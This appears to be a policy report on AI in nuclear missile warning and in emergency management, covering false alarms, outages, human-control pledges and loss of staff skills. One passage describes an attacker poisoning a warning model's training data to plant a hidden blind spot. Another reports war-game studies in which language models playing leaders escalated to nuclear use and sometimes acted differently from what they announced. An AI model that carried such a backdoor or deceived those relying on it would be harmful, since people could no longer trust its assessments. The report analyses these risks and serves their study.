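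### What AI could improve

The US military is already developing AI for missile warning. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other tools could compare a suspected launch with known heat patterns or detect unusual sensor behaviour. Agahi reports no measured reduction in false alarms from any of these tools.

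The past false alarms show which of these tools might help. In 1979 and 1980 the errors arose after the sensors had taken their readings, so better missile recognition would not have helped. A program that compared each warning with the sensor readings could have caught the errors, but that doesn't require AI. In 1983 a model trained to recognize sunlight reflected off high clouds might have rejected the warning, but the warning system was new and its builders probably had few examples of such reflections. Russia later changed its hardware and software to filter them out and collected years of data on them.

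Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If software had cut the six-minute assessment of November 1979 to two minutes, leaders would have had four more minutes to make a decision or a telephone call. Before a crisis, AI could search satellite images and seismic recordings for signs of nuclear tests or unusual military movements, which might reassure a government that its rival was not preparing to attack. During a crisis, a language model could list options that tired advisers had overlooked, such as sending a private message through a third country.

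### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

Whether AI makes a crisis easier to manage depends heavily on how the software presents its results. If it combines satellite and radar data into one score, say an 87 per cent chance of attack, the officer may no longer notice that the radars have detected nothing. If the same model processes both sources, one flaw could corrupt both, a common-mode failure like those in the lower rows of the table above. Officers might then lose the kind of independent evidence that exposed the American false alarms.

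*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS in Singapore, argues that automation bias would add to this problem, especially under pressure, because a machine's recommendation can seem more objective than a colleague's. The US military used AI to help identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab during that war, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

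An enemy could also try to deceive the system. An attacker might corrupt its training data to make it ignore a particular kind of threat, and the flaw might stay hidden until a crisis. If a model has learned to dismiss harmless signals, an attacker has an incentive to disguise an attack as one of them. Ordinary sensors can be deceived too, but officers may find it harder to work out why a complex model has reached its conclusion.

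Governments may not use the time that AI saves to deliberate. If one government believes that its rival can assess a warning and respond in two minutes, it may feel pressure to prepare an equally fast response, and both would then have less time to discover an error. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could also make nuclear threats more effective, which may give governments another reason to want it. The threat becomes more believable because a leader can back down, whereas an automatic system might not. Their earlier evidence came from survey experiments, which measure how people respond to a described threat and can't show how a president would act in a crisis.

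AI could also threaten the forces that deter a surprise attack. Countries hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some would survive to retaliate. Suppose a country has 100 hidden missiles and an enemy can find and destroy 80 of them, leaving 20. If AI analysis of images and sonar let the enemy find and destroy 99, only one would survive. The country might then launch on an uncertain warning rather than risk losing almost all its missiles. It might do the same if it merely believed that the enemy had this ability.

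### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Several experiments have examined how language models act when they play national leaders. An early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models in a fictional world of eight countries. In each run, one model controlled all eight countries for 14 turns, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each model played each scenario ten times, for 150 runs in all. All five models escalated in some form, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

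In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer contests between two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack, and random accidents occasionally made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

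At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of Payne's games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to make concessions or withdraw. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models but 75 per cent of those with a deadline, where it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. These percentages come from very few games; GPT-5.2, for example, played only four open-ended ones against other models. Still, this sensitivity to deadlines is worrying in a model that might advise a government, because governments must respond to a nuclear warning within a limited time.

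Payne had no human players for comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular choices. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

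The models' behaviour can also be adjusted. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier war-game design with two changes that required no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a more cautious adviser, but it also means that the escalation rates partly reflect the instructions and the rules of the game. For instance, all 21 of Payne's games had a winner, and 18 ended in a knockout, whereas a real leader can regard a crisis that nobody wins as a success.

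Such games can show that a model gives reckless advice under some conditions, which is a good reason to test it before officials consult it. They can't measure how often real leaders would take that advice, and they don't test missile detection. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to proliferation and arms control, where governments might use language models long before any missile warning.

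### Which states have promised human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Recent statement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
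| Russia | National report, 2026 | Human judgement plays a decisive role, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | People take ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons systems |
| France | National report, 2026, citing a joint paper of 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Joint paper, 2022, with similar wording endorsed in 2024 | The same as France |
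| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Response to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Supports the principle and urges nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |

The wording of promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons matters because AI is likely to be used in warning systems well before anyone lets it order a launch. The American, British and French promises cover actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. A joint statement by China and the United States in November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the American military's definition, a person is "in the loop" if they must select and authorise a weapon's targets, and "on the loop" if they can only intervene to stop it. But the nuclear powers have not agreed on common definitions and are not discussing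 how to enforce their promises.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling for continued human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

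No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, the American, British and French governments objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. These objections are consistent with these governments' promises of human control, but suggest they are reluctant to let other countries define what those promises mean.

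Diplomacy in 2026 did little to close that gap. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without agreement, according to UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that in early December the 75 countries that have ratified a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for keeping such weapons under human control because of the risks from AI, but that the nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

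A government could adopt more specific rules without waiting for a treaty. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. A similar rule for AI would require officers to see the separate satellite and radar readings beside the model's assessment, and to investigate any disagreement before they reported an attack.

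## What happens when AI-dependent emergency systems fail?

American officers could dismiss the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could still read the sensors directly when the main display was wrong. An emergency office that runs on cloud software may have no comparable backup when the software stops. The best-documented recent failures began outside AI systems, but they are the best available guide to what would happen because AI tools run on the same kinds of computers and networks.

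### What a cloud-based tool needs

A county that uses a cloud-based AI tool to summarise field reports during a flood needs electricity and a working internet connection at its office. The tool needs current data, such as river levels or the incident records that staff type in. The model runs on the supplier's servers, which have to be working and may be in a region with a disaster of its own. If something breaks, someone at the supplier has to be available to help. The contract also has to be in force. FEMA lost its field-assessment program, FACT, when a contract lapsed.

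If each of the six things the tool depends on works 99 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, the tool works about 94 per cent of the time (0.99⁶) and is unavailable for about 21 days a year. If a disaster cuts the reliability of power and of the network to 80 per cent each, the tool works only about 61 per cent of the time.

In a survey for RAND, Jensen and colleagues found that 78 per cent of AI products for emergency managers need a continuous connection, 11 per cent tolerate short interruptions, and 10 per cent work fully offline. About 44 per cent also need staff to keep supplying data, which is hard to do during a response. The survey counted 68 per cent of the companies as not advertising round-the-clock technical support, including about 9 per cent for which the researchers could not tell. Some companies may offer support that they don't advertise.

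An emergency system that relies on its supplier's servers can fail when those servers go down, even if the local connection works. Jensen and colleagues suggest that buyers ask where the servers are and what happens if the connection drops for ten minutes or for a day. Large departments can neglect such questions too, as HHS did when it launched HHS Protect without a contingency plan.

### Ten agencies with one supplier

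When agencies share a supplier, all their systems can fail at once, which is called a common-mode failure. Suppose ten agencies each have a system that is down 1 per cent of the time. The table compares ten independent systems with ten that depend entirely on one supplier.

| | Independent systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agencies down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is down | 9.6% | 1% |
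| Chance that two or more are down | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

If ten agencies rely on the same AI supplier and its system is down 1 per cent of the time, they all lose their systems together for about 88 hours a year. Independent systems would each be down just as often, but they would rarely all fail at once, so the agencies could nearly always cover for each other.

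Ten agencies may well get more reliable service from one big supplier than from ten small ones. If that supplier is down only 0.1 per cent of the time, each agency's service becomes much more reliable, but all ten lose it at once for about nine hours a year. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what the agencies do in those nine hours. It probably is for payroll, but probably not for emergency calls if nobody has a fallback.

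### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed many of the Windows computers running its software. The update affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), but many of those machines belonged to public services. Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's website listed 41 American states as customers.

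The 2024 global IT crash affected emergency calls differently in different places. In Phoenix and Portland, operators could still answer 911 calls but had to record the details by hand. Police in Middletown, Ohio, told the public that 911 calls were not getting through, and state troopers in Alaska published other numbers to call. In New Hampshire, operators could see calls coming in but could not answer them, according to Insurance Journal's *Global IT Crash That Blocked 911 Calls and Grounded Planes Eases* (2024). FEMA's public alert system kept working, but the crash affected some broadcasters that relay its warnings.

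*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage's effect on American hospitals. The researchers were already checking over the internet whether hospitals' systems responded, as part of a project to detect ransomware. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34 per cent) had disruptions that coincided with the CrowdStrike update. Of the 1,098 failed services they examined, 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8 per cent lasted more than 48 hours. The researchers could not tell from these checks whether any patients were harmed or whether staff found ways around the problem.

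CrowdStrike corrected the update after 78 minutes. Repairs took much longer because computers that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so someone had to fix them in person. ECU Health, a system of nine hospitals in rural North Carolina, had 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices. Most devices recovered after a restart, but staff had to repair 729 by hand (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025, *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*). The hospitals stayed open and recovered most devices within a day.

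Dennis and colleagues, most of whom work there, credit a rehearsed plan and staff who knew the wards. They also acknowledge some luck. The update arrived just after midnight, when many of the servers that run the patient record system were idle and so were unaffected. Nurses had recently received mobile phones, many of which still worked and let them record medication. Even with a plan, more than two hours passed between the first reports and the call to the executive in charge.

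CrowdStrike has since told Congress that it tests updates more thoroughly and releases them gradually. If an update goes to 1 per cent of customers first, a fault like this one should reach only those customers before the company notices it.

### The loss of CodeRED

American counties and cities used CodeRED to send warnings by phone, text and email to residents who had signed up. In November 2025 a criminal group attacked it with ransomware and stole users' data, including passwords. The owner, Crisis24, took the service offline on 10 November and later shut it down permanently. Dozens of agencies went without it for about two weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack*.

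Some places waited longer for the replacement for CodeRED. Weld County in Colorado did not announce that it could send alerts through the new system until 16 December, according to *Crisis24 to serve as emergency notification system for residents* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that the replacement relied on a backup from the previous March, so some accounts were missing. Residents who had signed up over the summer might reasonably have believed they would still receive warnings.

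The attack also cut some agencies off from their main backup. FEMA runs a national system, IPAWS, through which approved local authorities can send a warning to every mobile phone in an area, whether or not the owner has signed up. Many counties reached IPAWS through CodeRED's software, so the two routes shared a component even though they had looked independent. As a precaution, IPAWS disconnected authorities that used the software, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025).

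The backups available after the loss of CodeRED varied by place. Beltrami County in Minnesota could still ask the state to send a phone alert, but Muller (2025) warned in *CodeRED Decommissioned* that this would be slower. Stanton County EMA, a local emergency agency, planned to use sirens, local media and direct notice from police and fire crews. South Carolina also lost its CodeRED connection to the federal system, but the state's emergency division, SCEMD, could still reach that system through other software.

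Weld County had a long-standing agreement under which neighbouring Larimer County would send alerts on its behalf. Weld County needed this agreement because its CodeRED representative was not returning calls or emails, according to *CodeRED Alert System offline; no impacts to 9-1-1* (2025).

The outage seems to have done less damage than it could have. Sonoma County (2025), for instance, reported that it had no active emergency and could still send alerts. A two-week outage during a bad fire season would have been a much harder test.

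### The outages of November 2026

Technical failures hit several large American organisations within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists failures at Microsoft on 11 November, the Federal Aviation Administration on the 13th, JPMorgan Chase on the 16th, and Apple and the National Security Agency on the 17th. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage.

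The FAA stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November and resumed them at 8:15. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that a flood of data from two sites had disrupted radar feeds and radio links at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the sites, though the FAA was still investigating the root cause. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely because some radar and radio channels kept working. Medical, police and military flights continued. The FAA then switched off the suspect function on about 60 similar routers elsewhere in case they had the same fault.

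The NSA's internal classified network was disrupted for three days, and the agency staggered its employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed security fixes to PHP, a programming language used in many websites and other systems. Some machines did not restart properly after staff installed the fixes. According to sources quoted in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), intelligence work on the Middle East did not suffer.

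AI's part in this was indirect. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP the month before, and organisations everywhere rushed to fix them. A rushed fix can break a working system, which seems to be what happened at the NSA. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) points out that it is not certain AI found the flaw the agency was fixing.

As AI finds more software flaws, emergency agencies will have to choose more often between installing a fix quickly and leaving a known weakness open while they test the fix. Suppose a hurried fix has a 2 per cent chance of stopping a dispatch system for eight hours. Testing it for a week first would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, but would leave a 1 per cent chance of an attack that stops the system for two weeks.

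expected hours lost, fixing at once = 0.02 × 8 = 0.16

expected hours lost, testing first = 0.005 × 8 + 0.01 × 336 = 3.4

With these invented numbers, the agency should install the fix immediately and be ready to work without the system for eight hours. It could do better by updating one server at a time while the others keep running.

### AI in attack and defence

Official warnings about AI-assisted attacks became more urgent in autumn 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

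Defenders also use AI. In November the security company Calif used it to help find a flaw in Java, a widely used programming language. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix, and American authorities urged organisations to install it. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them.

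The British advice is reassuring for an agency that already follows good practice, but a county emergency office with two employees may have nobody to install fixes in the week they appear. A cloud supplier can be safer for such an office because it can install a fix once for all its customers. But a single attack on the supplier of CodeRED took away alerts in the counties that used it.

### When the disaster takes out the power

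When a supplier has an outage, the rest of society still works, so people can use telephones, drive to a neighbouring county and listen to the radio. A catastrophe that leaves people needing help may also remove the means of organising it.

Wildfires have already disrupted emergency communications on a small scale. In 2016, as fire approached Gatlinburg, Tennessee, officials spent 15 minutes discussing whether to send an evacuation order through the federal alert system. Power and mobile service then failed, and many people in the fire's path never received the order, according to ProPublica. More than a dozen people died. A language model could have drafted the order in seconds, but the officials spent those minutes deciding whether to send it. Phone alerts can also arrive hours late if a fire destroys mobile towers, according to Yan's *A ‘dangerously unacceptable breakdown’ led to errant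 or delayed evacuation warnings*.

Preparation helps but does not guarantee that emergency systems will work. Officials in Paradise, California, had practised emergency alerts and simulated evacuations after a fire in 2008, and their county had access to CodeRED and the federal alert system. The warnings still failed when a much worse fire struck in November 2018, according to the Harvard Ash Center (2026).

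A nuclear war could cut power and communications across whole countries, perhaps for months. Cloud tools would be useless in the affected areas even if the supplier's data centres survived elsewhere. Relying on a neighbouring county, as Weld did, would also fail if that county had lost power and communications. A severe pandemic would not damage the equipment but could leave the supplier's engineers too ill to work.

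An AI model on a local computer would need little power. A workstation that draws 500 watts for eight hours uses 4 kilowatt-hours, which a small diesel generator can produce from perhaps 1.5 litres of fuel. Lack of current information would be a bigger problem. A local language model could translate leaflets or search a medical manual, but it would have no data on which bridges had fallen. Google's flood model can run on a government's own machines, but it needs new weather data every day.

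A collapse in the supply of chips would take effect more slowly. If 10 per cent of an office's working computers fail each year and it cannot replace them, 59 per cent still work after five years. Stored spares would slow the decline. The shortage would do the most harm where governments needed more computing capacity, for instance to process millions of relief claims, because cloud suppliers would be short of chips too.

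### What each fallback costs

Few suppliers publish prices, so the table compares the kinds of cost.

| Fallback | Main costs | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | Computers, technical staff, updates | Lost connection; supplier's outage or closure | Missing live data; long power cuts without a generator; faults in the local software |
| Paper procedures | Printing, upkeep, slower work | Almost any computer failure | Very heavy caseloads; records that exist only on computers |
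| Drills without the system | Staff time | Unclear roles; outdated contact lists; forgotten skills | Shortages of equipment or people |
| Second supplier | Another contract, more training, two sets of data to maintain | Failure of, or attack on, one supplier | Components that both share; regional loss of power or network |

A second supplier is worth its cost only if its system can keep working when the first one fails. If two systems are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a shared cause, that rises to more than nine hours. An office that pays for a second service should find out whether the two use the same data centre, login system or security software. South Carolina's second route to the federal alerts would not have helped if its software had also depended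 on CodeRED.

Paper backups cover the widest range of failures, but they are slow. Suppose a dispatch centre has five operators who take four minutes over each call with the computer and six on paper. Together they can handle 75 calls an hour with the computer and 50 on paper. On a normal day with 40 calls an hour, paper is fast enough. In a disaster with 100 calls an hour, the queue would grow by 25 calls an hour with the computer and by 50 on paper. The centre would need extra people who know the paper forms, or a rule about which calls to take first.

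Local models suit offices with technical staff and work that does not depend on live data. Companies may offer a local version even of products they sell mainly as cloud services, but Jensen and colleagues advise buyers to check that the company still fully supports it. Offices also need to install the local copy before an emergency, since they cannot download it once the network is down.

For a small office with little money, paper procedures and drills are probably the best place to start. Two four-hour drills a year for 20 people take 160 hours of staff time and require no new equipment. A security executive quoted by CPO Magazine recommended sirens, radio, messages that officials have approved in advance, and drills for the loss of the alert system itself.

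Los Alamos County in New Mexico learned from residents that phone and email alerts were of little use when communications failed. The county relied on other channels during a communications outage on 11 November 2025, according to its notice, *CodeRED system limited due to security event* (2025). The county recommends its AM radio station, among other sources.

A drill is most informative if managers switch off the AI system without notice, at a time when an interruption is safe, and simulate a disaster's workload. They can then measure how long it takes to warn the public and how many staff still know how to do the work manually.

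## Does reliance on AI and contractors erode government expertise?

Manual backups work only if staff still know how to do the job. When a tool does the work, experienced staff get out of practice and new staff may never learn how to do it. Managers may also cut experts because a tool seems to replace them. An agency may then have nobody left who can judge what it buys.

Researchers have measured how doctors and pilots lose skills through lack of practice, but have hardly measured this in emergency managers. American disaster, weather and health agencies lost many experts in 2025, but mainly for reasons other than AI.

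### Doctors and pilots out of practice

The most direct evidence that using AI can erode skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones (Zhou, 2025). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025).

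The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou points out that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

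A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of similar software. The six experienced doctors found sizeable polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the software, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish result is probably more relevant to an emergency agency, because an outage removes the tool while staff still rely on it.

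*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If emergency work is similar, staff may remember how to fill in a paper log but be slow to notice that a river reading makes no sense.

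A tool can be worth having even if it weakens unaided skill. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, software raised adenoma detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent, a gain of 8 percentage points. If doctors lose 6 points when working without it, as in Poland, and the software is available for a share *u* of examinations, then

average gain = 8*u* − 6(1 − *u*)

This is positive whenever *u* is above 43 per cent. To cancel the benefit at 99 per cent availability, a case missed during an outage would have to matter about 130 times as much as an extra case found on an ordinary day. That is implausible for colonoscopy, but less so for a flood-warning office whose software fails in the same storm that causes the flood.

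### Do beginners still learn?

The software clearly helped the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, who found sizeable polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had it and 39.5 per cent with it. The rate was 36.3 per cent after the software was removed, but by then their patients were older and had different conditions. After adjusting for this, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference from the initial rate, so the doctors seem to have learned little from the software. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting improvement or decline.

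Evidence from education suggests that AI's effect on learning depends on how the tool is designed. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. A trainee who writes good situation reports with a language model may likewise seem competent but do worse without it.

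Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found more encouraging results among 5,172 customer-support workers whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled workers gained the most. Those who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it was unavailable during outages, which suggests that they had learned from it. The work is similar to that of a disaster-aid call centre, though the company did not choose at random who got the assistant first.

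### Who notices when a tool is wrong?

Experienced staff are better at catching a tool's errors, but still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent. An agency that loses its experts therefore also becomes more vulnerable to automation bias.

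Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians who had AI training. Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effects are.

Buyers can also fail to notice that a whole product works badly. Hospitals were using one model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Staff can spot an absurd prediction about one patient, but finding that a model performs poorly on average takes someone who knows how to collect the outcomes and compare them with the predictions. Emergency managers may be no better at noticing such problems, since those who trained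 on AI damage maps showed little interest in how the model had been evaluated.

### Contact tracing by contractors

England's contact-tracing programme in 2020 relied heavily on contractors, though it involved little AI. NHS Test and Trace paid companies including Serco and Sitel to supply about 18,000 call handlers. The National Audit Office reported in December 2020 that they were busy for only 1 per cent of their paid time in mid-June. Local public health teams reached nearly all the contacts they handled that autumn, compared with roughly 60 per cent for the national call centres and website. This difference overstates the local teams' advantage, because many of their cases were in places such as care homes, where contacts are easy to find.

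Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in March 2021 that the programme was still using about 2,500 consultants, at an average daily rate of around £1,100. Hiring outsiders was reasonable in May 2020, when no public body had thousands of spare staff, but it was harder to justify nine months later, when the programme could have trained its own staff.

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that reliance on consultants reinforces itself. Officials learn by doing difficult work, so an agency that gives this work to consultants learns less, becomes worse at judging their advice and needs them again. Lord Agnew, the Cabinet Office minister, similarly complained in a leaked 2020 letter that consultants "infantilise" the civil service.

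The argument is plausible, but it is hard to establish whether outsourcing causes weak capacity or results from it. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) found that English hospital trusts that spent more on consultants tended to be less efficient, but troubled hospitals may also be the most likely to seek outside help. Test and Trace began with a shortage of public staff, so its outsourcing was partly a result of weak capacity as well as a possible cause.

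### Why American agencies lost experts

FEMA's losses are the best documented. These figures come from GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026); the American fiscal year starts in October.

| Period | Departures | New hires | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 2,767 | 3,952 | 22,855 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 2,791 | 4,275 | 23,863 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 4,321 | 2,907 | 25,134 |
| 1 October 2025 to 16 May 2026 | 2,545 | 134 | 21,742 |

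In the last period, FEMA hired one person for every 19 who left. By April 2026 it had 20,968 staff, about 8 per cent fewer than its 2023 average. The loss of experience was much greater. FEMA normally had 95 to 100 senior executives and lost about 13 a year, but 58 left between January 2025 and January 2026.

AI does not explain these cuts, which GAO traces to presidential orders to shrink the federal workforce. GAO also found that FEMA had not analysed what staff it needed. *Reimagining Disaster Response in the Age of Chaotic Austerity* (Mears, 2026) reports that the January 2025 order setting up a review of FEMA cited concerns about political bias and a loss of focus. A later plan would have cut the agency to 11,383 people, although FEMA's offices had recommended 23,000 (NOTUS, *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*). In September 2026 a federal judge ruled the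 plan to halve the workforce unlawful (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half was unlawful*).

After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, FEMA struggled to answer survivors' calls because it had fewer call-centre staff. The *New York Times* reported that the agency answered nearly all calls on 5 July but only about 16 per cent two days later, after contracts with call-centre companies had lapsed. The government disputed the report. FEMA also expected to borrow about 240 people from other agencies for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 the year before.

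FEMA was short of available field staff even before the cuts. Only 15 per cent of its field workforce was available when the Texas floods began, but the share had been 4 per cent in November 2024. No hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025, according to *Trump's Katrina Is Coming* (Stancil, 2025), so the smaller agency did not have to respond to one that season.

In September 2026 FEMA's new administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as coordinating the emergency services to protect lives and property and keep operations going (Gardner 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). IAEM's *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007), the profession's older statement, also includes reducing hazards beforehand and helping communities recover, which the new definition doesn't mention. If FEMA staffs itself to match the new definition,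 it may lose specialists in both areas, but it is too early to see any effect.

The National Weather Service lost roughly 600 people in 2025 through dismissals, early retirement and resignations, as part of the same drive to shrink the government. Several offices launched fewer weather balloons, and the service later received permission to hire about 450 people. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the losses affected its forecasts.

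In March 2025, the US health department announced that it would cut about 2,400 jobs at the CDC to save money and return the agency to its core work on epidemics. In October, it sent layoff notices to more than 1,000 CDC staff, then withdrew about half of the notices within days as mistakes. The effect of these cuts on outbreak detection is hard to separate from the effects of other changes at the agency.

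There seems to be no well-documented case of one of these agencies cutting experts because AI had replaced them. However, Project 2025, a plan by the Heritage Foundation and other conservative groups, proposed that the National Weather Service commercialise its forecasting, partly on the grounds that private forecasts were more reliable.

### What AI weather models still need

Better AI forecasts could make that proposal more tempting, but the models depend on public weather services. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on about four decades of weather data from ECMWF, the European forecasting centre. ECMWF reconstructed this record by combining measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with a physical model of the atmosphere. GraphCast also needs a similar estimate of the current weather to start each forecast. A government that launches fewer balloons therefore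 risks making AI forecasts worse as well as conventional ones.

Some newer models, such as Aardvark Weather, forecast directly from observations and can run without a physical model. They still need the observations, and their developers used the reconstructed record to train them.

### How AI can help offices short of experts

The case for AI is strongest where an office has little expertise to lose. Many state and county offices cannot hire a hydrologist, an epidemiologist and a procurement lawyer. In October 2026, FEMA's administrator told states to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help, according to Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026).

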